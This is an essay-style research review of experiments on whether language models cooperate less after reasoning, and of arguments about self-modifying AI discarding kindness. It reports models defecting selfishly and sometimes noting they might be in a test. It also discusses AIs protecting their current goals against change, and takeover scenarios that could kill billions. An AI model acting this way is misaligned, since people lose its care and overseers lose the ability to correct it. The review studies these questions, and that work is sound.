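Such an agent would also have to judge what its kindness was worth, and models are weaker at work whose results no program can check. METR's November tests included some tasks of this kind. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Estimating what a customer's goodwill will be worth in five years is more like these tasks than like repairing software, because the answer comes late and other causes affect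 it.

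## Experiments on language models that reason before choosing whether to cooperate

Language models allow a fairly direct test of whether calculation replaces kindness, because researchers can compare the choices a model makes immediately with those it makes after reasoning. Most of these experiments use economic games, in which a player can give up points so that others gain more. The idea came from research on people. In 2012, David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak found that people who decided quickly gave more to their group than those who took longer, though psychologists still dispute what this means.

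### The public goods game and the prisoner's dilemma

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested eight models on several games of this kind. In their public goods game, four players start with 100 points each. Every player either keeps the points or contributes them to a group project, which doubles them and splits the result evenly among all four. If $k$ of the other players contribute, a player earns

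$$\text{keep: } 100+50k, \qquad \text{contribute: } 50+50k.$$

Keeping the points therefore always earns a player 50 more than contributing them. But each player ends up with 200 points if everyone contributes and only 100 if nobody does.

Their prisoner's dilemma has two players, who again start with 100 points each. Each can give all 100 to the other, who receives double the amount. One player's earnings are:

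| | The partner gives | The partner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| The player gives | 200 | 0 |
| The player keeps | 300 | 100 |

Giving or contributing counts as cooperation, and keeping the points counts as defection. A player who plays once and cares only about their own points should defect in both games, like the selfish agent in Bear and Rand's model once it has worked out that an encounter is one-off.

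### Less cooperation after reasoning

Li and Shirado tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that answers without a long chain of thought, in one-shot public goods games, with 100 trials in each condition. It contributed in 96% of games when it did not have to write out reasoning steps first. When it had to write five or six steps before choosing, cooperation fell by about 60%. In a separate test, GPT-4o gave an answer and then had to reflect on it, consider the outcomes and answer again, which reduced cooperation by 57.7%. With 15 reasoning steps, it still contributed in 33% of games, so it did not consistently keep its points. This fits the finding that models become less consistent when they reason for longer.

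Next, Li and Shirado compared pairs of models from four companies. Each pair had one model that answers directly and a related model, or a setting of the same model, that reasons first. They added the dictator game, in which the model has 100 points and decides how many to give to a partner who has none and can't respond.

| Model | Reasons first? | Cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma (of 100) | Cooperates in the public goods game (of 100) | Average gift in the dictator game |
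|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 95 | 96 | 50 |
| o1 | Yes | 16 | 20 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | 96 | 100 | 47 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Yes | 3 | 2 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 3 | 23 | 49 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 100 | 99 | 41 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | Yes | 96 | 93 | 32 |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025 and are several generations old. Reasoning greatly reduced cooperation by OpenAI's and Google's models in the two cooperation games. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly changed, so reasoning alone doesn't remove cooperation. DeepSeek-V3 defected in 97 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas without reasoning first, so a model can also be selfish by default.

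The dictator game is the clearest test of generosity because the giver can't get anything in return. A player who cares only about its own points would give nothing, and working this out takes almost no calculation. Reasoning made every model less generous, but the models that reasoned still gave between 28 and 42 points on average, and o1 gave nothing in only 16% of trials.

o1 also did less to enforce fairness. In one game, a player took points from another, and the model could pay 6 points to take 30 from the offender. GPT-4o did so in 98 of 100 trials and o1 in 59. Li and Shirado interpret this as withdrawal from cooperative effort, since o1 did not do anything openly hostile.

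### Calculators that earn less

Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four, in every possible mixture, and had each group play ten rounds of the public goods game. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. These totals appear to be the surplus that a whole group created. If so, the maximum is 4,000, since four contributions add 400 points in a round, and the GPT-4o groups captured 98% of the available gain and the o1 groups 18.5%.

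In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it shared in GPT-4o's contributions while contributing less itself. But GPT-4o then contributed less, and groups with more o1 players earned less overall. In groups with two of each, cooperation started at 57.5% and ended below 50%.

The o1 players therefore did worse by their own measure. Each was right that keeping its points would earn 50 more in the current round, but gave too little weight to how the others would react. Li and Shirado did not tell the models in advance that the game would repeat, which makes o1's mistake partly understandable in the first round but not in the ninth. A more complete selfish calculation, like the one Bear and Rand's deliberating agents make in repeated encounters, might have restored much of the cooperation that o1's reasoning removed.

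### The aim that reasoning supplies

Li and Shirado's prompts described the rules, said that everything else was uncertain, and asked for a choice, without giving the models an aim. A player who wanted the group to have as many points as possible would always contribute, since each contribution turns 100 points into 200. But in one trial, GPT-4o broke the decision into five steps and added a selfish aim of its own in the last one, "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest".

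Reasoning generally seems to lead models to treat an open question as a problem of maximizing a number. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, gave models choices such as a certain $5 or a 10% chance of $100, which is worth $10 on average. Reasoning made the models' preferences more consistent, and when the prompt did not specify a goal, models that reasoned tended to choose whatever had the highest expected value. A person might weigh how much they would mind ending up with nothing. In an economic game, the obvious number to maximize is the player's own score.

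Li and Shirado suggest a reason for this. Some of the techniques behind reasoning models came from programs that play poker, where one player's gain is another's loss, and the models may have inherited a habit of treating every game that way. This is speculative, but it would resemble how training on chess removes any tendency towards mercy.

Giving a model a selfish aim has a stronger effect than letting it reason. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instructed six models to maximize their own points in four kinds of one-shot game, including the prisoner's dilemma. All the recent models defected almost every time, whether they reasoned first, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did, or had reasoning switched off, as Gemini 3 Flash did. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, still cooperated about half the time.

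For models that have a selfish aim, then, defection no longer depends on reasoning at the time of the choice. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that companies now train all their models, including those that answer directly, on text written by reasoning models. If so, the models that answer directly have learned to give quickly the conclusions that reasoning models worked out, much as AlphaGo Zero's network learns from the results of its own searches. Comparing a model with and without reasoning would then miss part of the effect of reasoning, because the model's direct answers would already reflect it.

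### Recalled answers and worked-out ones

Many textbooks present the prisoner's dilemma along with its standard answer, which is to defect, so a model that reasons about the game might only be recognizing it and recalling that answer. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) reported a test that helps to separate recall from reasoning. It used the harmony game, which looks like the prisoner's dilemma but has different payoffs. If the partner cooperates, a player gets 8 points for cooperating and 7 for defecting. If the partner defects, the player gets 7 for cooperating and 3 for defecting. Even a selfish player therefore always does better by cooperating.

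Three older models that answer directly, including GPT-4o, cooperated only about 60% of the time. They often copied their partner's last move or reacted to its reputation, although neither mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, which reason first, cooperated in every round. When the researchers set thinking effort to the minimum, Claude defected once and the other two never did. The reasoning models evidently use the payoffs they are given and do not defect just because a problem resembles the prisoner's dilemma.

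Other evidence suggests that the effect depends on what models conclude from their reasoning in a particular game. *The Memory Curse* (2026) compared models with and without a written chain of thought. Many cooperated 100% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma or the public goods game either way. But in the traveller's dilemma, cooperation fell from 85% to 8% for one Qwen model and from 100% to 35% for a Gemma model.

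In the traveller's dilemma, two players can both earn less by reasoning further. In a version that Tewolde and colleagues used, each player names a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, both receive that amount. Otherwise both receive the lower price, with $2 added for the player who named it and $2 deducted for the other. If both name $5, each gets $5, but naming $4 against $5 earns $6, so a player has a reason to undercut. Naming $3 against $4, or $2 against $3, also earns $1 more than matching, so two players who follow this reasoning to the end get $2 each. If both stopped after the first step, they would get $4 each.

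### Differences between developers

De Melo and colleagues mainly studied a 20-round prisoner's dilemma. Each player earned 5 points if both cooperated and 3 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 7 and the other got 2. The models knew the number of rounds, and their partners followed a script. The three reasoning models cooperated 91% of the time with a generous partner and 18% with an exploitative one.

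The last round is the nearest these games come to a case where kindness brings no benefit, because the partner can no longer respond. Defecting against a partner who cooperates earns 7 points instead of 5. De Melo and colleagues' figures for the last round with a generous partner, pooled across the partner's reputation and facial expressions, give these cooperation rates:

| Developer | Older model, answers directly | Newer model, reasons first |
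|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 100% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 100% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 73% | Gemini 3: 61% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 72% | GPT-5.2: 0% |

People in an earlier study with the same design cooperated in 52% of such last rounds. The harmony game showed that all three newer models can reason about payoffs, but in this round one always cooperated and another never did. This is the best evidence in these experiments against the claim that calculation by itself removes kindness. De Melo and colleagues caution that the older and newer models also differ in training data, size and safety training, so the table can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

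Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, compared 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models behaved much alike in games of competition and coordination, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Which company developed a model predicted its cooperation rate better than its size, generation or reasoning ability did. Cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% across successive small OpenAI models, while it rose from 8.3% to 56.8% across Google's Flash models. Both companies' models became more capable, so greater capability doesn't push cooperation in a single direction.

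Affonso's data also include two models that ran both with and without reasoning. The two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3% and 39.8% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without reasoning and 26.5% with it. These differences are much smaller than those Li and Shirado found in 2025.

In the tenth and last round, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time, compared with 10 to 20% for people in similar experiments. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than half the time up to the ninth, then never in the tenth. Affonso suggests that the Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, while the Gemini models cooperate to build a reputation and then exploit it. But the Claude models may not be inclined to reason backwards from the last round. Their cooperation is also conditional. Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after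 its partner had cooperated and 4.5% after its partner had defected, which is closer to tit-for-tat than to concern for the partner's welfare.

Instructions can override a model's disposition to cooperate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated around 70% of the time in Affonso's tests, but it almost always defected when Tewolde and colleagues told it to maximize its own points. Part of the difference may be that their games lasted one round and Affonso's lasted ten. Still, the disposition would offer little protection if one sentence in a prompt could remove it.

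A model's written reasoning isn't conclusive evidence of why it cooperated. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) found cases where a model clearly treated one partner differently but did not give the relevant fact about that partner as the reason in its chain of thought. Models also sometimes wrote that they might be in a test. Points and numbered rounds make that easy to guess, and a model might behave differently with a real customer.

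### Reasoning that leads to cooperation

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a longer public goods game, with 15 rounds. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to a common pool, which grew by 60% before the members shared it equally. The copies could join a group whose members could reward or punish each other. Four models that answer directly contributed 14 to 19 tokens on average, and people in the original experiment contributed 18. o1-mini contributed 5, and once explained that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff".

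The same study also contains a result that goes against its title. OpenAI's o3-mini has low, medium and high settings for how much it reasons, so the researchers could vary the amount of reasoning within one model:

| Reasoning setting of o3-mini | Average contribution (of 20) | Average earnings per round | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.3 | 43.7 | 0.22 |
| Medium | 11.1 | 41.5 | 0.71 |
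| High | 12.6 | 37.0 | 0.88 |

More reasoning went with larger contributions and lower earnings. Punishment probably explains much of the loss. A punishment costs the punisher one token and the target three, so it destroys four, whereas a reward only moves a token from one player to another. At the high setting, the copies earned less than the 40 tokens each would have had if nobody had contributed, rewarded or punished. The high setting had only one run, so the trend may not be reliable, but these results show no sign that each increase in reasoning makes a model more selfish.

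Other models cooperate after reasoning when a selfish player would have grounds to do so. In Tewolde and colleagues' experiments, models obtained about 59% of the possible gain from cooperation when they played repeatedly for an uncertain number of rounds, compared with 7% in one-shot games. They obtained 80% when they could agree on binding contracts. Most of the models justified their choices by their own payoff. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that OpenAI models, including the early reasoning model o1-preview, went from no cooperation to perfect coordination in a repeated public goods game once they could send each other messages.

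The most striking case involves partners that resemble each other. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine models a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and a score for how similar the other player was. Suppose mutual cooperation earns 2 points each, mutual defection earns 1 each, and a lone cooperator gets 0. Let $q$ be the probability that the partner makes the same choice as the model, and suppose that otherwise the partner defects. The expected earnings are

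$$\text{cooperate: } 2q+0\,(1-q)=2q, \qquad \text{defect: } 1\cdot q+1\,(1-q)=1.$$

Cooperating is better whenever $q$ is above one half. Six of the nine models roughly followed this rule, always defecting when the score was 0% and always cooperating by the time it reached 80%. More reasoning effort brought models closer to the pattern the theory predicts.

Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is valid, since the model's choice doesn't cause its partner's. GPT-5.4 mini treated the partner as independent and defected even at 100% similarity. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 were easy to fool, responding even to similarity scores that supposedly came from coin tosses. The cooperation that did occur was not kindness in this report's sense, because the models mostly explained it by their own payoff and rarely mentioned the other player's welfare. A model that cooperates because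 its partner is nearly a copy of itself doesn't have that reason to help people.

Some reasoning models also refuse to help when they would lose nothing by helping. In the collaborative task of *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), the agents gained by sharing information freely, but several treated each request as a negotiation. Clear reasoning in favour of withholding cooperation appeared in 39.3% of the private thoughts of OpenAI's o3, but in none of those of Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. Because o3 had nothing to gain by holding back, this looks more like a misapplied bargaining habit than an accurate selfish calculation.

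### Longer reasoning and honesty

Honesty is another kind of considerate behaviour, and reasoning has had the opposite effect on it to the one Li and Shirado found. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), mostly at Google DeepMind, gave models everyday dilemmas in which being honest meant losing something. In one, a manager praises someone for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the manager means losing a raise, which the researchers varied from $1,000 to $100,000. The models had to choose between giving the teammate credit and staying silent. They answered either at once or after reasoning for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences.

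The models favoured the honest option about 80% of the time when they answered at once, and less often when honesty meant giving up more. Reasoning made every model family tested more honest, and longer reasoning generally increased honesty further. People, by contrast, tend to become less honest when they have time to think.

Better arguments don't seem to explain why the models became more honest. Yuan and colleagues had another model read the reasoning without its conclusion and predict the choice. The second model predicted about 97% of honest choices correctly but only 53% of dishonest ones, about as good as guessing. The reasoning before a dishonest choice often read like a balanced list of pros and cons.

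Yuan and colleagues propose that honest answers are more stable than dishonest ones. Rewording the question, sampling a new answer and adding random noise to the network's internal values changed dishonest answers more often than honest ones. On this account, a long chain of thought disturbs the model many times, and each disturbance is more likely to push it out of a dishonest answer than out of an honest one.

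This can't be the full explanation, because GPT-4o's quick answer in the public goods game was cooperative and reasoning moved it away from cooperation. It may matter that the games give the model a score of its own, which reasoning can easily turn into an aim. In the dilemmas, the raise goes to the person asking for advice and the model only recommends what to do, so the researchers did not measure how it would act if it had something to gain.

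Yuan and colleagues tested only models that had been through post-training, and they leave open whether that training makes dishonest answers unstable. If it does, the effect of further reasoning depends on which answers training has made stable, and a model with a stable habit of deceit would probably become more deceitful the longer it reasoned.

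## Arguments about a mind that can rewrite its own habits

In those experiments, a model could reason its way to a less kind answer in one game, but it still tended to be kind in the next. A mind that could change its own workings might remove that tendency permanently. Nobody has seen a machine do this, so the case rests on argument. Philosophers and economists worked out parts of that argument long before anyone applied it to AI.

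### The argument from efficiency

The argument that a superhuman mind would replace kindness with calculation doesn't require that mind to be an ideal optimizer. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they expect AIs to have finite resources, though they don't expect most of them to value efficiency for its own sake. An agent that wastes less gets more of whatever it wants, so an agent with nearly any aim has a reason to look for waste. A shop owner who refunds every customer without question might notice that a few people abuse the policy and start asking for receipts. The owner has improved on a blunt habit without working out the best possible refund policy.

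In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares describes how an AI might remove its own kindness. Suppose training gives an AI some niceness, but the niceness operates only when the AI reasons about particular people. When it thinks about game theory in the abstract, it reaches unkind conclusions, as game theorists often do. When it notices the conflict, it might accept the theory's conclusions, remove its niceness and get the same benefits by other means. For example, two AIs might let each other inspect how they think, or merge into one agent as soon as they meet. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that any early progress in giving an AI humane goals could be "undone in an afternoon" once the AI starts to reflect.

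An agent has to meet several conditions before it would make this change:

- It recognizes its kindness as a habit.
- It has some other aim that the habit serves.
- It expects a replacement to be worth the cost of changing.
- It can check that the change did what it intended.
- It does not value kindness for its own sake.

### Finding the habit, and the aim behind it

An AI could know that kindness is generally a habit without finding that habit in itself. A language model that has read arguments like Soares's can repeat them, but its own considerate replies may come from many narrow rules, as its arithmetic does. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that today's AIs understand their own networks no better than people understand their neurons. In the summer of 2025, they asked the free version of ChatGPT how it would like to be different, and it said it wanted to remember earlier conversations and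 understand emotion better. They don't think the answer is informative, because language models will also say they are hungry. They expect that AIs will eventually be able to edit themselves or design successors that are easier to understand.

Limited self-knowledge protects an agent's habits less than it seems to, because the agent can override a habit it cannot remove. Someone who lends money too readily can't rewire their brain, but they can make it a rule to wait a day before answering any request. An AI could write itself a similar instruction, or let a separate program make certain decisions.

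The need for a separate aim is a bigger obstacle. Since Darwin, people could learn that natural selection favoured kindness because it led to more descendants. Hardly anyone has responded by neglecting their friends to donate more sperm or eggs. Yudkowsky and Soares use this example to explain why an AI that understood its makers' intentions would not adopt them. People judge possible changes to themselves by what they want now, and an AI would do the same.

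The same reasoning applies to any kindness an AI already has. Suppose a model became considerate because raters rewarded considerate replies. Learning this would give it a reason to stop only if it was being considerate to get good ratings or something else it wanted. Soares's story therefore works for an AI that is nice in order to win allies, or for one whose company has told it to maximize profit, but not for one whose niceness serves no further aim, even if that niceness began as a by-product of training.

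### Whether the change is worth making

An agent that does have such an aim still has to compare what it would gain with what it would risk. Suppose it expects $n$ more encounters. Calculation would change its choice in a fraction $q$ of them, with an average gain of $g$ each time, and would cost $d$ more per encounter than the habit does. Let $K$ be the cost of making the change, $r$ the chance that the change goes wrong, and $L$ the loss if it does. Replacing the habit pays when

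$$n(qg-d) > K + rL.$$

With a million encounters, $q = 1/50$, $g = 10$ and $d = 0.15$, the left-hand side is $1{,}000{,}000 \times (0.2 - 0.15) = 50{,}000$. If making the change reduces that gain by 10,000 and botching it would lose 10 million, the agent should make the change only if the chance of botching it is below 0.4%. If calculation changed only one choice in 100, the swap would be a net loss even with no risk of botching it.

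Checking brings $r$ down. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) discusses Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its goals only after proving that the change is useful by its present goals. Nobody can write such a proof for a large neural network, partly because nobody can state exactly what its goals are. A real AI would have to rely on tests, as companies do, and KataGo's losses to strange play show that millions of ordinary games can fail to reveal serious weaknesses. An edit could also damage other abilities. When researchers switched off the neurons for one arithmetic rule, a model got worse at other sums too. Removing kindness might similarly harm an AI's ability to predict how people feel, if the two share parts of the network.

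These risks favour small, reversible changes over removing the habit entirely. An agent could stay kind in general and calculate only when much is at stake, as in Bear and Rand's model. This would save most of the effort of calculating without removing the habit.

### An agent that is attached to its kindness

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a mind that valued kindness for its own sake would not replace it with calculation. Their efficiency argument applies to AIs that "don't otherwise prefer" to do the work in an emotional way. They distinguish having a drive from approving of it. A person who watches a raccoon fiddle with a sealed container may feel some kinship, because people like being curious and also like seeing curiosity elsewhere. People likewise have kind impulses and approve of kindness, but an AI might have the impulses without the approval.

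In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out when an agent that can rewrite itself will keep its current goals. The agent has to foresee how a rewrite would change its behaviour and judge the resulting future by its current goals. For example, a hospital machine whose only goal is to feed patients might feed ten a day and earn one point for each. It could rewrite itself to earn 1,000 points for a day spent doing nothing. If it scores the future by the new goal, it makes the change because 1,000 is more than ten. If it uses its current goal but fails to foresee that it would stop working, it expects to go on feeding ten patients and sees no harm in the change. If it uses its current goal and foresees that it would stop working, it refuses the change because it expects to feed nobody.

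An agent of the last kind that valued people's welfare would keep doing so however clever it became, since it would judge each improvement by the values it already had. But Everitt and colleagues' result concerns agents with a precise goal, which a trained network may not have and people certainly don't. Yudkowsky and Soares describe someone who drives to the grocery store only to buy food, grows fond of the route after a hundred trips, and misses it after moving to another city. If AIs also come to value what began as a means, kindness could be protected as an end. But their ends could also change in untidy ways.

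Soares gives the example of a person who loves making snide remarks about a rival group, has a slight doubt about it, and gives it up on reflection. The pleasure was much stronger than the doubt, but the doubt was about the pleasure itself, so reflection favoured the doubt. He also imagines an AI that is nice only to people it can see through its camera. When it notices the inconsistency, it could extend its niceness to people out of sight or stop being nice to anyone. He admits that these particular examples are implausible, but uses them to argue that small differences in how a mind settles its conflicts can lead to large differences in how it turns out.

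This is a good reason to distrust predictions about a mind that reflects on itself, including the prediction that its kindness will disappear. Yudkowsky and Soares note that some people who once thought slavery was no concern of theirs came to see that it mattered. They expect an AI to differ because people are often torn between spite and harmony, while an AI might be torn between drives with no human counterpart. They add that an AI that doesn't care about human welfare probably has no desire to care about it either. The disagreement therefore depends on what training makes an AI care about.

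### How little kindness would be enough

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues that a small amount of kindness might survive and be enough to matter. He defines kindness narrowly, as a willingness to spend some resources on helping weak agents get what they want, simply because they exist. He thinks humanity spends well over a millionth of its resources this way, even though it kills many animals for other purposes. Minds produced by a messy process have many preferences, and the more they have, the more likely it is that at least one favours the weak. A very small preference also uses so few resources that there is almost no selection pressure against it. Christiano therefore doubts that anyone can be confident that an AI would devote less than a trillionth of its resources to people.

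The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. An AI that controlled 500 stars like the Sun could therefore leave the Earth all its sunlight by giving up less than a trillionth of its energy. Sparing the Earth would take a larger share of the AI's resources at the start, when the Earth holds most of what it can use. In the same exchange, another participant guessed that sparing the planet would delay an AI's expansion into space by about a month, and Christiano thought this was roughly right.

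Soares replied that an AI could satisfy people's preferences in many ways, most of which they would regret. It might grant wishes that ruin the people who make them, or not know what to do with a baby's wishes. Christiano answered that a helper who saw that its help was unwelcome would try something else or leave people alone. This seems right for a mind that cares what people think of its help, but a mind could care about human happiness and give human opinions no weight.

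Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, questioned whether kindness to people would survive reflection. People once tried to respect the wishes of gods and spirits, and those who stopped believing in them did not feel they had become less caring. A much more capable mind might likewise decide that "the people who happen to exist" is a confused category, and prefer to be kind to better minds it could create. A mind that foresaw this outcome and disliked it would avoid that line of thought, as in Everitt and colleagues' analysis. But it might not foresee the outcome if each step along the way seemed reasonable.

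Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, because an AI that cared slightly about people might still fight them for control or have stronger preferences that conflicted with their survival. He also accepted that an AI will stop being kind if developers train it for long enough on tasks where kindness is a serious disadvantage. His argument is a persuasive reason not to be nearly certain that reflection would remove every trace of concern for people. It gives much less reason to expect that concern to survive continued training, or competition in which AIs that spend nothing on people grow faster than those that spend a little.

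### Choosing not to calculate

A mind might keep its kind habits even if it cares only about results. Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and Morality*, describes a "sophisticated consequentialist", someone committed to living the life that has the best consequences, but not to calculating consequences before every act. In an emergency there is no time to calculate, and working out how long to think would itself take thought. Calculating can also prevent the best act, as when a timid employee deliberates about asking for a raise and loses the nerve to ask.

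Railton's main example is Juan, whose job keeps him apart from his wife, Linda, so that they normally meet every other week. One week she seems low, and he makes an extra trip to see her, although he knows the fare would do more good as a donation to Oxfam for a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton says that Juan does the wrong thing here but may still have the right character. If he were the sort of person who would stay at home and donate the fare, he might be more cynical and self-centred, and do less good over his whole life. If this is correct, a mind can do better by its own standards when it has an affection that sometimes overrules its calculations.

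Railton's defense of Juan's devotion to Linda depends on human limits. People can regulate and refine their own characters only so far, and Railton compares only the characters that Juan could actually have. A mind that could edit itself precisely would have more characters to choose from. It might become devoted to Linda on ordinary weekends but send the money when the village's need was great enough. The better it became at adjusting its own dispositions, the less reason it would have to accept Juan's less precise one.

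Juan's devotion also depends on its justification, since he would try to live differently if he stopped believing his way of life was morally defensible. Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, object that this condition is the problem, and that removing calculation from the person's motives doesn't solve it. Anyone relying on such a friend has to hope that the justification holds. Linda is fairly safe because Juan wants the world to go well, but people who relied on an AI with some other aim would be safe only while its kindness served that aim.

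*The Alienation Objection* describes another strategy, in which the aim itself includes direct concern for particular people. A mind with this aim could, like Hare's archangel, calculate every act and still treat people well.

### Visible kindness and trust

Railton imagines an all-knowing demon who punishes people terribly unless they reason as Kantians. Consequentialists would then have good reason to become Kantians, and perhaps to erase consequentialism from human memory. Other people can act like a mild version of this demon by avoiding partners they suspect of calculating.

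The economist Robert Frank built a theory of conscience on this idea. Frank (1987) writes in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* that there can be great advantage in "being known to be a blusher", even though a blush gives away a lie. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* illustrates the problem with a kidnapper who would like to free his victim but fears that she will turn him in. She promises not to, but she would lose nothing by breaking the promise, so he can't believe her. The economist Thomas Schelling suggested that she reveal a terrible crime of her own, so that each could turn the other in. Few people have such a crime to reveal, and Frank thinks that in ordinary life emotions such as guilt make promises believable.

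One of his examples is a pair of friends who consider opening a restaurant together, where each could cheat the other. Suppose an honest partnership earns each of them 10, a successful cheat earns 16, and someone who stays out of the business earns 2. An honest person is looking for a partner and accepts only candidates who seem honest. If that person judges character correctly with probability $t$, the candidates can expect

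$$\text{honest: } 10t+2(1-t), \qquad \text{cheat: } 16(1-t)+2t.$$

Honesty does better when $t$ is above about 64%. At 50%, which is guessing, the cheat expects 9 and the honest candidate 6.

The evidence that people can judge who will cooperate is mixed. Levine, Barasch and three colleagues ran four experiments with prisoner's dilemmas and found that people take reliance on emotion as a sign that someone will cooperate. This shows that emotion wins trust, but Frank's argument also requires that people can tell who will defect. *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* reports that they can't do so from small talk. A language model can also produce warm words easily, so emotional language from an AI is a poor guide to what it will do.

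A mind that can rewrite itself fits Frank's theory better than a person does in one respect, because it could deliberately give itself a conscience. *Emotions as strategic signals* argues that Frank has to rely on the philosopher David Gauthier's much-criticized idea that a rational agent can adopt a disposition to cooperate and then stick to it. The problem is that the agent would still gain by cheating when the moment comes. The article concludes that emotions can secure cooperation in games where each player wants to cooperate as long as the other does, but not in the prisoner's dilemma. A self-editing mind could avoid this problem by removing its own ability to cheat. But if it can install a conscience, it can probably remove it later, so its partners would need to verify both the conscience and whatever prevents its removal.

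How much this protects people depends on how much the AI needs them. If the candidate in the restaurant example could earn 12 alone, it wouldn't be worth being honest to win anyone's trust. A superintelligence could similarly have no need for people's trust but still need the trust of other AIs, which it could perhaps win by letting them read its code. Its visible commitments would then cover those AIs but not people.

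### Reasons for an AI to leave itself alone

A capable AI might also be reluctant to change itself. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, points out that an AI that builds a better AI faces the same danger as the people who built the first one. In his example, a company rewards an AI for making paper clips, and the AI comes to value bending metal. It then trains a more capable successor on the same reward. The successor discovers that casting clips is faster than bending them, and comes to value casting. This would please the company, but the first AI would have created a powerful rival for the metal it wants to bend.

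Researchers have seen training produce unintended goals like these. In one case they rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual world where keys were always scarcer than chests. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it gathered every key, including those that could open nothing, because it had learned to value keys.

Salib extends the argument to milder improvements. An exact copy of an AI would compete with the original if their goal were "the metal that I bend". Faster hardware could change a mind's priorities, because a much faster mind gives up different things when it spends time on a problem. A comment on the AI Alignment Forum, where Salib writes as petersalib, adds that an AI risks losing its goals whether it builds a successor or edits itself, and that the new version would not want to change back.

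Salib argues that whether an AI holds back from improving AI depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognizing this risk, improving AI systems, and making an improved system share its goals. Salib expects them to arrive in that order, since most people can understand the risk, few can advance the technology, and nobody has solved the last problem. AI progress would then level off for a time at around human ability, at least if the AIs could decide.

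Under Salib's argument, an AI has a reason to be careful with its own goals, including any kind ones, but an AI indifferent to people would have the same reason to stay indifferent. Salib accepts that this reason disappears once an AI can reliably pass on its goals. Deleting one habit is also a much smaller step than training a new model, so an AI could consider it safe even if it thought training a new model was reckless.

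An AI's reluctance to change may not matter much, because companies decide when to retrain a model. Salib grants that people may push on even if the AIs would prefer to stop. The models that METR tests have kept improving because people keep training them. Further training can weaken a kind habit without any mind deciding to remove it, just as AlphaGo Zero's training weakened habitual moves that led to losses. An AI can also become more capable by using better tools while its goals stay the same. An assistant that starts using a program to track which customers are worth keeping has replaced some of its goodwill with calculation without rewriting anything in itself.

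### Which habits would last

No physical mind can calculate everything exactly, so every one will keep some habits, but those need not include kindness. Mistrust of strangers and hoarding are habits too. An AI that looked for waste in itself might remove those and keep its generosity, if generosity brought better results. Neither limited computing power nor a drive for efficiency is enough to determine whether kindness would survive.

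Even a habit of treating others well can take many forms. Soares lists several details that can vary, including how far a mind adopts another's aims, how long its patience lasts, which kinds of cheating it notices, and how it guards against people who only pretend to be friendly. Human ancestors developed their version of this habit in small groups, with slow brains built from a limited set of genes. An AI might instead have endless patience with partners that disclose their code and none with anyone who can't.

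The need for trust doesn't guarantee that an AI's habits will benefit people either. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* models people who decide whom to trust by watching who contributes to a shared project. Contributing requires a sacrifice, so it shows that someone will probably make the sacrifice of returning a favour later. The stability of this arrangement doesn't depend on how much the group benefits, so it would work just as well if the contribution helped nobody, as with some displays of loyalty. A society of AIs could therefore hold firmly to demanding habits that kept its members honest with one another but did people no good.
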